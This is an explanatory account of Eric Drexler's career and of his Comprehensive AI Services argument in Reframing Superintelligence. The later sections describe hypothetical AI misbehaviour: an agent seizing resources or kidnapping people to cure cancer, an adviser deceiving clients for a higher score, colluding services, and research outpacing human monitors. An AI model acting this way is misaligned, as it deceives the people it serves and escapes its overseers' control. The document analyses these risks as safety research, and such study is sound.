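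The committee concluded that the performance such systems could eventually attain, including their range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency, could not be reliably predicted. It also could not say which line of research would lead to that performance. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connect with the theoretical models.

The committee did not repeat Smalley's verdict that the machines are impossible, and it identified no mistake in Drexler's physics. But it declined to rely on his calculations, and so did not accept the lower bound on performance he had calculated, which is a prediction that engineers could do at least that well. Supporters stressed the more welcome part of the report, its call for experiments. Foresight Institute's headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*,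 is accurate, although a committee that found the existing evidence inadequate would be expected to call for experiments.

### His reputation by about 2010

By 2010 the scientific question was still open, but Drexler had largely lost the contest over who spoke for nanotechnology. The word he had popularised now covered a great deal of ordinary chemistry and materials research, and he had started calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion. In 2004 *The Economist* headlined a piece on him *Nanotechnology's unhappy father*, and Ed Regis profiled him in *Wired*. In *Wired article on Drexler*, a comment on Foresight's website, a reader called JohnFaith summed up the profile as the story of a man who had lost control of the direction of his ideas. JohnFaith also complained that Regis had left out the best evidence for Drexler, which is that living things assemble molecules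 all the time.

Smalley was not the only prominent chemist to criticise assemblers publicly. Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* noted that George Whitesides of Harvard also did so in the 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. An admiring article about Smalley in MIT Technology Review assured readers that his were not the "ravings" of a trendy futurist. Drexler's allies could be just as rude. Freitas and Merkle compared organic chemists who comment on nanomachines to the explosives expert who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Edwards judged that the debate was huge to the participants but mainly an entertaining diversion for other nanotechnologists.

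The tone of the exchange probably hurt Drexler more than its content. David Berube, a science communication scholar, described it in *Nano-Hype* (2006) as two people talking over each other. James von Ehr, founder of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, thought Drexler had hurt his own cause by picking a fight with a Nobel laureate. Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin (2011) later studied the debate as boundary work, the sociologists' term for scientists' efforts to settle who counts as one of them. They drew attention to its publication in a trade magazine for chemists, which gives a dispute some of the authority of science without requiring the evidence that a journal would. That helps to explain how the exchange could affect Drexler's standing without resolving the chemistry.

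He was not an outcast. US national laboratories hosted the 2007 roadmap he helped lead, and he still followed the work of experimental scientists closely. In the newsletter of interviews, he praised Nadrian Seeman, who built structures out of DNA, and the protein designer David Baker for making the kind of components his soft path requires. Both had won a prize named after Feynman. The historian W. Patrick McCray paired Drexler with Gerard O'Neill, the designer of space colonies, in *The Visioneers* (2013). McCray coined the word for people who do technical work on a future they imagine and also campaign for it in public. The description fits Drexler well and helps explain the disputes, because chemists were judging a research proposal while much of the public was reacting to a picture of the future.

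Futurists thought much more highly of Drexler. Hal Finney, a programmer active in those circles, read Smalley's 2001 article the day it reached him and told a mailing list that it had nothing new for anyone who already knew Smalley's criticisms (Finney, 2001). In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003) declared Drexler the winner and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and lengthen human life. Such readers already took long-range forecasts about technology seriously, and the opinion of a Nobel laureate in chemistry did not put them off.

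## How did he come to Oxford, and when did his work turn to AI?

Drexler came to Oxford in 2011 as a specialist in nanotechnology. His earliest AI talk there with a firm date is from December 2014. He continued to work on nanotechnology alongside AI for several years.

### The programme and the institute

Two accounts of Drexler's arrival seem to conflict. Sandberg writes that he joined FHI in 2011. Oxford Martin School's *Exploring a timeless landscape* (2011), a public lecture notice, describes him as an Academic Visitor with a different body, the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology.

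Both are right, because the programme was an FHI project. The Oxford Martin School, which under an earlier name had paid for FHI's first years, agreed in 2011 to a second large round of funding, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. Bostrom directed both the programme and the institute. In *Oxford*, a message to a mailing list, Sandberg (2012) passed on a job advertisement for the programme. Its heading names FHI, the school and the Faculty of Philosophy, and it gives an address in Littlegate House, where FHI had its offices.

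The job was the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship, a three-year post on the long-term future of machine intelligence, named after a technology investor. The programme therefore had a post set aside for AI within months of starting. Drexler later held a position also named after Tamas, but in 2012 he was a visitor, and it is unclear from that title whether Oxford paid him.

His method of exploratory engineering suited FHI, which, according to Sandberg, used it in its own studies of future technologies. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* describes a plan to study a few technologies in detail and others more broadly. It gives machine superintelligence as its example of a technology to study in detail, and mentions nanotechnology only in a list of the members' fields.

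### Nanotechnology first

Drexler gave the programme's first public lecture, on physical law and the future of nanotechnology, on 10 November 2011, after an introduction by Bostrom. Oxford Martin School's *The next technological revolution?* (2011) reports that he started from the premise that the potential of technology has never changed, because the laws of physics set it. The "possibility space" lies between those limits and existing technology. He argued that, for atomically precise manufacturing (APM), this space includes desktop computers with a billion processors and materials 100 times stronger than steel.

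Professors of condensed matter physics, biochemistry and electronics were in the audience, and the discussion afterwards covered routes to the technology, its effect on employment and its risks. The school's report of the evening does not mention AI.

In May 2012 Drexler took part in a seminar with Bostrom and the Oxford physicist David Deutsch on how to analyse the limits of technological progress. The programme's list of publications later included "Constructor theory", Deutsch's attempt to restate physics in terms of which transformations are possible. Deutsch's question is close to Drexler's, but this doesn't show that either man influenced the other. Drexler was still mapping possibilities in November 2013, when someone at FHI photographed his diagram of "technology space", by then covered in annotations.

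His main publication of these years was *Radical Abundance* (2013), which sets out an updated strategy for reaching APM. The programme counted it among its results, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Drexler spoke about the book in Oxford in January 2014, when Oxford Martin School's *Radical abundance* (2014) still described him as an Academic Visitor.

He had the same title that October, when he discussed APM with Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI who was looking for opportunities for philanthropists. Beckstead (2014) recorded in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* that Drexler recommended paying for meetings where experts would assess whether advanced APM is feasible, compare the routes to it and write a new roadmap. He thought that if enough people agreed on a route and funding was available, it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of starting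 a well-run programme.

Drexler also explained why earlier efforts had failed. He said the 2007 roadmap had the wrong sponsors, lacked influential participants and made recommendations that were too diffuse. He alleged that there had been pressure first to prevent the National Research Council's 2006 review, which examined his own ideas, and then to make it report a negative conclusion. He added that the review's call for more research had disappeared from the executive summary.

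### The first AI work

Eight weeks after that conversation, on 4 December 2014, Drexler gave a talk at FHI on how people might use superintelligent problem-solving safely. Sandberg suggested that he write a brief summary, which became a 17-page technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), dated April 2015. The report proposes compressing a learning system until it contains very little knowledge, then teaching it only what a narrow job requires.

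Between the talk and the report, he had another conversation about APM, with participants including Dario Amodei, who was then advising the funder and now heads the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) includes one short passage on how APM would affect AI. Drexler said that APM could produce arrays of billions of processors, each running at a billion cycles per second on less than a millionth of a watt. A billion of them would therefore use less than a kilowatt. He estimated that a given amount of computing would need roughly a millionth of the power.

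Drexler drew this link himself, as he had in *Engines of Creation*. The 2015 version covers only the hardware, not how fast an automated engineer would think.

He also noted that AI had a technical research agenda for safe development, while APM had none. He did not think APM needed one to prevent large-scale accidents, since factory machinery has nothing in common with grey goo. Someone would have to make a dangerous product deliberately, which he considered a problem mainly for institutions. FHI's worry about AI, by contrast, was unintended harm.

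### From visitor to senior research fellow

The Oxford Martin School's grant to the programme ended in 2015. By September 2016 Drexler's title had changed to Researcher at FHI and Oxford Martin Senior Fellow, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016). The conversation was again about nanotechnology. He and Marblestone, a scientist at MIT, had just organised a workshop on a molecular 3D printer, with the US Department of Energy among its sponsors.

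The printer would be a self-assembled device that guides building blocks, each of a few hundred atoms, into programmed positions. Drexler estimated that a prototype would take three to six research groups and $10–20 million a year for three to five years, or $30–100 million in all. A Department of Energy official thought a prototype could attract funding even if it had no practical use. This was more encouraging than the response he had received in Washington ten years earlier, so Drexler did not become interested in AI simply because he had lost hope for APM.

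By then he was also writing at length about AI. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that he had been working on a collection of documents for two years, so he started it in about 2016. The collection had reached 30,000 words, and he had tried out its argument at FHI, at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and among the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area, a community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. FHI published the collection in January 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*, which presents advanced AI as a growing set of services.

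His later title, Senior Research Fellow for the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, appears in an undated profile on the Effective Altruism website. The profile describes his current research as work on advanced AI, including the automation of AI development, and presents him as best known for APM. He probably received the title after September 2016, unless "Researcher" was a loose description of the same job.

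### Looking for other civilisations

Drexler also worked with FHI colleagues on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that many estimates predict a galaxy full of civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. In February 2016 he was working on models of how life begins, and in June 2018, according to EA Forum, he published "Dissolving the Fermi paradox" with Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord.

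They argued that the paradox comes from treating very uncertain numbers as if they were known. Suppose a scientist thinks it equally likely that a galaxy contains 200 civilisations or none. The average is 100, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty. The real uncertainties are much larger, particularly about how often life begins, so even optimistic assumptions leave a substantial chance that nobody else is there.

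Drexler wrote a second paper, "The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare", with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and Michael Bonsall, and it appeared in the journal *Astrobiology* in 2021. They assumed that evolution had to pass through several very improbable steps to produce intelligence, and argued from the timing of those steps on Earth that most of the universe is probably empty.

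Both papers bear on FHI's central subject, humanity's chances of survival. A silent sky is a bad sign for humanity if civilisations are common at first and then vanish, but it is much weaker evidence about those chances if civilisations hardly ever arise.

### Why did he turn to AI?

By his own account, Drexler was interested in AI risk long before he wrote about it. In a historical note to the 2015 report, he dated his concern to about 1977, when he began studying advanced molecular technologies. He also recalled a conversation with Minsky in about 1990. Minsky had remarked that an infant learns language as a step towards getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers to do so.

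Around the same time, Drexler outlined to Minsky strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky told him to write them up, but Drexler put it off. When he retold the story in 2018, he called the delay "decades of procrastination on something important".

Both versions are Drexler's own recollections from 25 years or more after the events. The chapter on dangers in *Engines of Creation* supports the general claim, since it shows that he was worried about AI by 1986. The story explains why he had something to contribute when he arrived at FHI, but not why he started in 2014 rather than in 1995 or 2011.

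He came closer to an explanation in 2018, when he said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the situation had since reversed. He was describing acceptable opinion and did not say that the change had affected his own plans. His remark is consistent with what he told Beckstead in 2014, that policy research on APM would have little immediate impact until more people accepted that the technology was feasible. He might have moved to AI because people were ready to listen, but that motive is an inference.

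Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is the best-documented influence. FHI's study group on artificial general intelligence had discussed drafts of it, though Sandberg does not say whether Drexler was a member. The book came out in 2014, the year of Drexler's first dated AI talk at FHI, and his 2015 report begins with it. Bostrom had suggested that it might take a long time to fully solve the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. Drexler reasoned that if AI began improving itself rapidly before then, people would need temporary measures, and that competition and profit would lead them to use the technology whether or not it was safe. This is a stated reason for writing the report, but it does not explain why he changed fields.

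Money is a weaker explanation for why Drexler began working on AI. FHI's income rose substantially after *Superintelligence*, but by the time Open Philanthropy made its two large grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, he had already published one AI report and was well into the next. The grants may have made it easier for him to continue.

Progress in deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, certainly affected what he wrote. In 2018 he argued that earlier theorists had pictured advanced AI as a rational agent because they had no advanced AI to study and the only intelligent systems they knew were people. Theorists could now examine how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do, he argued. He had already cited deep learning practice as evidence in 2015. The boom in large language models came too late to be a cause, since OpenAI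 published its first paper on GPT-2, an early example, a month after *Reframing Superintelligence*.

The most likely explanation is that Drexler had held these concerns for decades, and that Bostrom's book gave him a precise argument to answer and colleagues interested in his response, though he has not said so himself.

### After FHI

Sandberg reports that the Faculty of Philosophy barred FHI from hiring or raising funds starting in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. He blames rigid rules and slow decisions. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

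Drexler still lives in Oxford and works on AI strategy. *About the Author*, the biography on his website, lists his main post in 2026 as Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, where he studies the geopolitical implications of advanced AI. He also advises the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team within FHI and became independent in 2021. Forethought, another research organisation, lists him as an affiliate.

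In the biography, he describes his present approach as building on his earlier work in molecular systems engineering, starting with the 1981 paper. In June 2026, GovAI described his current research and advisory work as covering both AI and molecular nanotechnology.

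## What does Reframing Superintelligence argue?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that AI could reach superintelligent ability as a growing collection of AI services, with no AGI agent at the centre. An AI service is an AI system of any internal design, viewed in terms of the task it performs for a user, who may be a person or another program. He called the full collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and included the development of new services in it.

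The 40 sections of Reframing Superintelligence began as separate documents that Drexler had been writing since 2016, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. They overlap considerably, and he admitted that he made only a modest effort to keep his terms consistent. But the central argument is short, and most sections defend one step of it or draw out a consequence.

### From research tasks to general intelligence

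The briefest version is in the slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, where Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the argument as a chain of questions and answers. With the reasons filled in from the longer work, it runs as follows:

1. AI systems come from research and development (R&D).
2. R&D consists of tasks. Section 1 mentions developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a worker who can do everything.
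3. AI can automate tasks. If advances in AI will eventually automate every human task, they will automate the tasks of AI R&D, because those are human tasks too.
4. Better AI automates more of AI R&D, which produces better AI. The improvement is recursive, but it happens across many systems and tools, and none of them has to rewrite itself.
5. A process that can develop any service people need is already general intelligence, even if no single system in it can do everything.

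Drexler presented the premise of the third step as a hypothesis. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people at everything has to accept the conclusion, but the argument doesn't establish when it will happen. As evidence that the process had started, he cited research from 2017 in which software tuned the settings of a training run, found better learning rules and designed parts of neural networks. Typically, such software proposes a design, trains it, measures its performance and uses the score to choose the next design. People still had to define the range of designs to search, and Drexler expected them to keep supplying the fundamental ideas for some time.

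When AI development is only partly automated, the work left to people limits how fast it can go. Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of the work on a new system and does it instantly. People still need a tenth of the original time to do the rest, so development goes at most ten times faster. At 99 per cent, the limit is a hundred times. Drexler wrote of "asymptotically" complete automation because the limit disappears only as the human share of the work approaches zero.

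The fourth step depends on how developers build AI systems. In section 10, Drexler described how developers combine general-purpose components and training methods with parts that others have already built, then train the result on data for a particular task. A program that does this job is a product of earlier R&D. When someone finds a better learning algorithm, every such program can use it. Research groups already improve one another's tools in this loose way.

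In the last step of the argument, Drexler redefined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to gain new abilities (section 3). A person gains an ability by changing their own brain, whereas a software process can gain one by building a separate system. Drexler wrote on a slide that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", does the work of the "G" in AGI, for "general". For example, if a client wants a service that doesn't exist yet, one service interprets the request and asks questions about it, others propose, build and test designs, and others monitor and upgrade the finished product. The client could use them all through a single interface without noticing the divisions.

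That equivalence holds partly by definition. In section 13, Drexler wrote that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide a service beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. But the model also depends on a claim that could turn out to be false, that people can build a comprehensive process out of separate services and match a single system reasonably well on cost and quality. His evidence is that software engineers already build large systems from parts with defined functions and interfaces. That makes the model plausible, but engineers divide up software partly because people can't keep track of it otherwise, and an AI developer might not have that limitation.

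### Agents as products

In the prevailing picture of AI danger at FHI, a system improves itself until it can overpower everyone else. Drexler argued in section 11 that such a system would have to be good at building AI before it could do that. Its developers would also have worked with weaker versions and know how to train and use them. They could apply the system's skill at building AI to ordinary development tasks. By the time anyone could build a dangerous self-improving agent, they could therefore use the same technology to build services. He thought the services would be easier to build, because an agent's builder has to fit every ability into one autonomous system.

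CAIS still contains agents, such as self-driving cars, and allows for far more capable ones with stable, limited tasks. These agents are among the products of the development process, which can keep improving without them.

Drexler usually wrote that superintelligent services "will (or readily could)" come before superintelligent agents. Most of his argument supports only the weaker claim, that they readily could. It shows that developers would have an alternative to building a risky agent, but whether they would choose it depends on their incentives.

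### Learning and competence

I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence by performance on intellectual tasks. Drexler objected in section 2 that the everyday word "intelligent" covers two qualities. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems. The expert could still solve them even if an injury stopped him from forming long-term memories.

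Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system, then release a fixed version that does its job without learning anything more. Even in reinforcement learning, which uses numerical rewards to strengthen successful behaviour, the trained system can work without rewards. A fixed version is easier to control because it doesn't change after developers test it.

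Separating the two also lets a developer pool the experience of many copies. Section 16 gives the example of self-driving cars. If N cars send their records to one training centre, the centre gathers experience N times as fast as a single car could. A thousand cars collect as much in an hour as one car would in about six weeks of non-stop driving. The developer pays for the training once, tests the new version and sends it to every car, so the training cost per car falls to 1/N, and a car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete.

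Developers can still build systems that keep learning after release, but Drexler claimed that this is optional and often the worse way to improve a product.

### Development and deployment

In the CAIS model, the systems that develop AI are separate from the systems that people use. A translation service, for example, does not need the tools used to build it. This separation lets developers use far more computing power to train a product than the product needs to run, and test it thoroughly before release.

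Drexler used the same separation to answer a common worry about oversight, that companies will be tempted to remove people from AI development altogether if people are slow and competition is fierce. In section 24, he distinguished basic research from application development. Basic research produces algorithms, components and tools, which need not affect the outside world until someone builds them into an application. It could therefore run at machine speed while people set its aims and monitor it from outside. Developing an application does need people, but finding out what they want is part of the job, so involving them isn't simply a delay.

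The argument about basic research depends on the monitors being able to keep up. Outside monitoring doesn't slow research down as long as the monitors understand what they see and find nothing wrong. If the research moves too fast for them to understand, they must either halt it or let it run unexamined. The section doesn't cover the details of monitoring, which Drexler expected to come from later experience and safety research.

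### Machine translation: broad knowledge, narrow task

Some safety proposals would keep a system harmless by restricting what it knows, as Drexler had suggested in 2015. This isn't always practical. For example, a system has to know some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and an ideal translator would also draw on psychology, history, philosophy and engineering. Yet the translator's task is small, since it only has to take in a piece of text, return another and stop. Drexler wrote this in programmers' notation as a function of type string → string.

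Section 21 describes Google's translation systems of the time. Google had trained one neural system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and its output was approaching the quality of average human translators. Another version handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar patterns inside it, which suggested that it had learned to represent meaning in some form. A later Google design had 137 billion parameters, divided among specialised sub-networks. Drexler expected translation systems to gain much broader knowledge in this way while their task stayed the same.

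But what would stop a very knowledgeable translator from using its knowledge for something else? Drexler's answer in section 8 is that optimisation would. Developers reward a system for good results and penalise it for the resources it uses. He described this in words, but a simple formula would be:

score = quality − λ × computing cost

Here λ (lambda) is the weight that developers give to cost. A translation system that uses computing time to plan how to gain influence costs more to run and translates no better, so it scores lower than one that only translates. The harder developers optimise, the less room they leave for anything outside the task. Drexler compared this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers have removed everything that doesn't help it go fast.

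Optimisation pressure removes a capability only if the resources it uses outweigh what it adds to the score. A translation system would keep its knowledge of psychology, because that knowledge improves the translations. If developers scored the system by how long people kept reading, the same pressure would favour using that knowledge to hold their attention. Strong optimisation therefore makes a system safer only if the developers measure the right thing. Drexler's conditions were that the objective be limited in space, time and scope, and that the score penalise resource use and side effects.

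Drexler also observed that nobody at Google had written a formal definition of translation. The training data, the scoring and the resource limits defined the task well enough. Safety researchers had worried about how to specify a goal precisely to a superintelligent system, but translation was a difficult task that had not needed this. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like it. Translation is a favourable case because its output is only text and the job has a clear end. He warned that applying similar knowledge to unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks.

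### Does a collection of services amount to one agent?

Drexler wrote in section 6 that there was an extraordinarily weak case for the idea that a collection of services might behave like a single agent with a single goal if every service is highly rational. He wrote that people often assumed this in informal discussions of AI safety.

The assumption draws on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

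Drexler replied that a system can satisfy these conditions for rationality without having any broader goals. A system that never acts satisfies them, as does one that values all outcomes equally or one that acts only once and so can't contradict itself. An AI translator can therefore be perfectly rational in this sense, however much it knows, and have no goals beyond translating the sentence it is given.

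Nor do rational members make a group that maximises anything. A standard example from voting theory shows why. Three systems rank three plans:

| System | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each system's ranking is consistent, but two of the three systems prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).

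Drexler's examples are systems with opposing jobs, such as one that proposes plans and another that looks for faults in them. He thought their conflict was useful to the client, who can also consult one without the other. The systems might still collude, and he devoted section 20 to preventing this. He also accepted that services could combine into something that behaves like a dangerous agent. His argument removes a reason to think this is inevitable, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

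### Why AGI agents offer "no compelling value"

Section 12 gives two reasons people had for thinking that AGI agents were unavoidable. Self-improving AI might become such an agent, or agents might be so useful that nobody could resist building them. Drexler thought that R&D automation removed the first reason, since AI can improve without any system improving itself.

Drexler argued that companies, armies and patients want results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design, a disarmed opponent or good medical care, and that each of these is a service. If the development process can produce any service on demand, an AGI agent adds nothing that people would pay for. He added in section 13 that an agent wouldn't be simpler, because it would need all the same abilities, a way to coordinate them, and a goal that motivates every useful task and no harmful ones. With separate services, developers can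 test each part, compare rival answers and have one system check another.

Competition is a difficulty because a commander whose AI acts immediately might defeat one who stops to read its advice. Drexler conceded this for tactical decisions in section 27, because missile defence and high-speed trading are too fast for people. He thought strategic decisions were different because they leave more time, the stakes are higher, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a choice of excellent options. Leaders can also approve rapid responses in advance, as the United States does in its nuclear strategy. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority. They may well keep it formally, but a leader who always accepts the AI's first option has in practice let the AI decide.

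Although Drexler argued that AGI agents offer "no compelling value", he thought somebody would probably build them unless others prevented it, because so many people wanted to achieve AGI for its own sake.

### What the orthogonality thesis implies

Drexler accepted the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, which underlie the argument that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous, but he used the first to limit the second. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system can have a small goal that it soon completes. Instrumental convergence applies to a wide range of goals, but not to small goals like this, and Bostrom's wording includes the condition that an agent's final goals concern the future. For example, a system whose goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing by surviving after it finishes.

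Bostrom had listed five intermediate goals that agents with very different aims would share. In section 19, Drexler explained how a world of AI services would pursue each goal without any agent planning to.

| Intermediate goal | Why an open-ended agent would want it | How it arises among services |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | It can't achieve its goal if it no longer exists | Users keep software that is useful and does not disrupt its own operation |
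| Keeping its goals unchanged | A later version with different goals would work towards those instead | Separate security services protect software from tampering but still permit upgrades |
| Greater intelligence | It could pursue its goal more effectively | Developers build more capable systems through many limited research tasks |
| Better technology | It could do more | Competition drives many separate R&D projects |
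| More resources | It could do more | Services earn resources by being useful, or take them by theft or fraud |

He called these tendencies tropisms, the term for the way plants grow towards light. The world economy already behaves like this, gathering resources and improving technology although nobody directs the whole of it. He argued that attributing a will to such a system would be a mistake. But he expected human organisations that use AI services to pursue the same intermediate goals eagerly. On this account, the owners' desire for power remains part of the problem even if the services have no such desire.

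Drexler argued in section 28 that nobody would have to give one system the whole job, even for a goal as broad as curing cancer. He was answering the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who had imagined a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer and steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. In Drexler's account, some systems would model cells, others would run experiments in particular laboratories, and others would compare research proposals. People would still approve the spending and the clinical trials, as the law already requires.

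The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, so it can't show that training will produce a system with a limited goal. A deadline alone doesn't make a system safe, because one that must make as much money as possible by Friday still has good reason to seize resources before then. Drexler's bounded tasks also limit resources and scope of action, and the safety of each service depends on someone setting those limits well.

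### Models of human approval

Limits keep a service from doing too much, but they give it no information about what people want. In section 22, Drexler proposed that developers train models to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. He took the idea from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had remarked that nearly everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about them. News, fiction, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy could serve as training data. Volunteers could then try to fool the model with difficult cases, and developers could train it further on its mistakes.

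A service would check its plans by using one model to predict the result of a possible action and another to predict whether people would approve of that result. A self-driving car, for example, could take its passenger to the chosen address while avoiding any manoeuvre that people would probably object to. If the second model predicted that people would care about an action but couldn't predict whether they would approve, the service could ask someone.

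The approval model can assess only the results that the other model predicts, so it won't flag a side effect the other model misses. Drexler therefore thought the method would work better against a plan with a perverse aim than against an accident. He expected the standard of approval to be fairly simple for self-driving cars but perhaps impossible to settle for tasks that affect society broadly, because people disagree about them.

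A system might also win approval by manipulating people. In section 25, Drexler suggested changing how developers score an AI adviser. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to a client who follows it and nothing to one who doesn't. An honest description persuades 30 per cent of clients, and a misleading one persuades 90 per cent.

- If developers score the adviser by the results it brings about, honesty earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 and deception earns 0.9 × 10 = 9.
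- If they score it by the results for clients who follow the advice, it earns 10 either way.

The second method gives the adviser no reason to deceive anyone. But clients may still prefer a flattering adviser to a good one, and Drexler admitted that competition for customers could favour harmful advice that people like.

### What he described and what he recommended

A slide describes the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and Drexler explained the difference in section 4. The descriptive part is that developers were already using a growing number of AI tools to build systems that translate, recognise faces or play Go. Drexler predicted that this pattern could extend to every task, and to superintelligent ability, without a sudden break.

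Drexler recommended that developers keep to the pattern deliberately, by building systems from separate, well-tested parts with limited tasks and by using some systems to criticise others. He considered it fortunate that the safe course resembled existing practice, because developers would more readily adopt safety measures that didn't slow them down.

The AI of 2018 supported the description well, but it was much weaker evidence for the prediction, because later systems might follow a different pattern. Drexler recommended that developers stay on this path because he thought they might leave it.

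In section 36, Drexler proposed interim safety guidelines that would explain why current research posed no catastrophic risk, record existing good practice, and give developers and safety researchers something to revise together. He acknowledged that the guidelines had a low bar to meet because there was no immediate danger. He also wanted more work on approval models and on ways to detect people who might misuse AI.

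More surprisingly, Drexler favoured shifting AI research towards automating R&D in the introduction, though this would speed up a process whose pace worried him elsewhere. He presumably thought it a better route to advanced AI than trying to build agents, but he did not discuss the trade-off there.

### The risks he conceded

Drexler wrote in his preface that if the dangers from AI's own choices are relatively tractable, the harder question is what people will choose to do with AI. Most of the risks he describes in section 14, "The AI-services model brings ample risks", come from people.

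A process that can develop any AI service can also develop an AGI agent for anyone who asks, unless someone prevents it. Drexler wrote that a badly directed agent could threaten human existence, but he hoped superintelligent services would already be available for defence. In section 32 he imagined surveillance to detect physical threats, and security systems tested against simulated attacks and installed before any hostile agent appeared. This might work if the defenders prepare in time and enough powerful governments cooperate, but he offered only a sketch and left open how to bring those conditions about.

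**People can misuse the services.** In section 18, Drexler gave a realistic example in which someone connects a reinforcement learning system to the internet and rewards it for moving money into certain accounts. The system could bet that a share price will fall, then make it fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A system with a bad objective and enough access could do great damage without modifying itself or wanting to survive.

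**Ordinary uses can be disruptive.** An AI service that helps one person may threaten another's job, business, privacy or military security, even if nobody means any harm. Both sides may have legitimate interests, so Drexler treated this as a political, legal and economic problem that technical safety work can't solve.

**People may welcome services that harm them.** Companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to choose messages for their appeal, whether or not they were true. Section 7 mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible. Narrowing the task doesn't protect people here, because the task itself may be harmful. Approval models might not help much either, because the users approve. Drexler thought the questions these services raise might be intractable.

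Drexler argued that interacting services could, by accident, begin to act like an agent with goals that nobody chose. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and he pointed out that evolution had produced human beings from much simpler ancestors. He wanted researchers to study how to design stable collections of services and how agents might arise from them. He thought the hardest cases would be adaptive agents that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals such as making money.

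R&D automation could bring all these problems sooner than people expect. Drexler also warned in section 34 that a developer with fast-improving private tools might pull far ahead of its rivals, concentrating the technology in very few hands. However, he argued in section 35 that small failures usually come before large ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones, so developers would have learned a good deal by the time the most powerful systems arrived. This argument is reasonable if progress is gradual, but the faster AI improves, the less time developers have to study each failure before they build the next system.

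## Which of his engineering ideas reappear in his AI work?

Drexler claims a general link in the biography on his website, but he wrote much less about it in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In section 28, on biomedical research, he mentioned molecular systems engineering as a possible source of radically better physical tools, and said such tools would not change his argument. Finding more specific links therefore requires comparing the texts, and most of them are inferences.

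### Automated engineering

The automated engineer in *Engines of Creation* generates variations on a design, tests them and keeps the best. Section 26 of the 2019 report describes an AI design system whose core works in a similar way, by "iterative generate-and-test". But Drexler does not cite the earlier book there, and generate-and-test is one of the oldest ideas in AI research, so he could have taken it from many other sources.

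A closer match, though also an inferred one, comes from his technical book, *Nanosystems*. A one-kilogram carbon product contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, too many for an engineer to specify one by one. Section 14.6 covers design automation, including languages for describing shapes, software that generates assembly procedures, and compilers, which translate instructions written by people into a form a machine can carry out. The design system in section 26 of *Reframing Superintelligence* also translates in steps, from a loose description to a technical specification and then to a tested design.

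A compiler needs a formal description to translate, whereas the 2019 system starts from a conversation with the client and has to work out what the client means. In 1986 Drexler called that ability "social AI" and distinguished it from skill at design. He expected later systems to combine the two, as the system described in Section 26 does.

Drexler also changed his mind about what to automate. In 1986 he compared a machine with a human engineer and calculated how much faster it would work. In his 2019 slides, he called research and development "a bunch of tasks to automate", which doesn't require an artificial engineer that can do the whole job. In the meantime, others had connected automated design with nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute argued that cheap factories would leave design as the largest remaining cost, which is a reason to automate design but doesn't affect how to divide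 up the work.

### Section 26: designing a bridge without an agent

Drexler used design engineering as his concrete example of a bounded planning task, one whose means and ends are both limited. The designer has finite materials, time and money, and the result is "bounded in space, time, and value".

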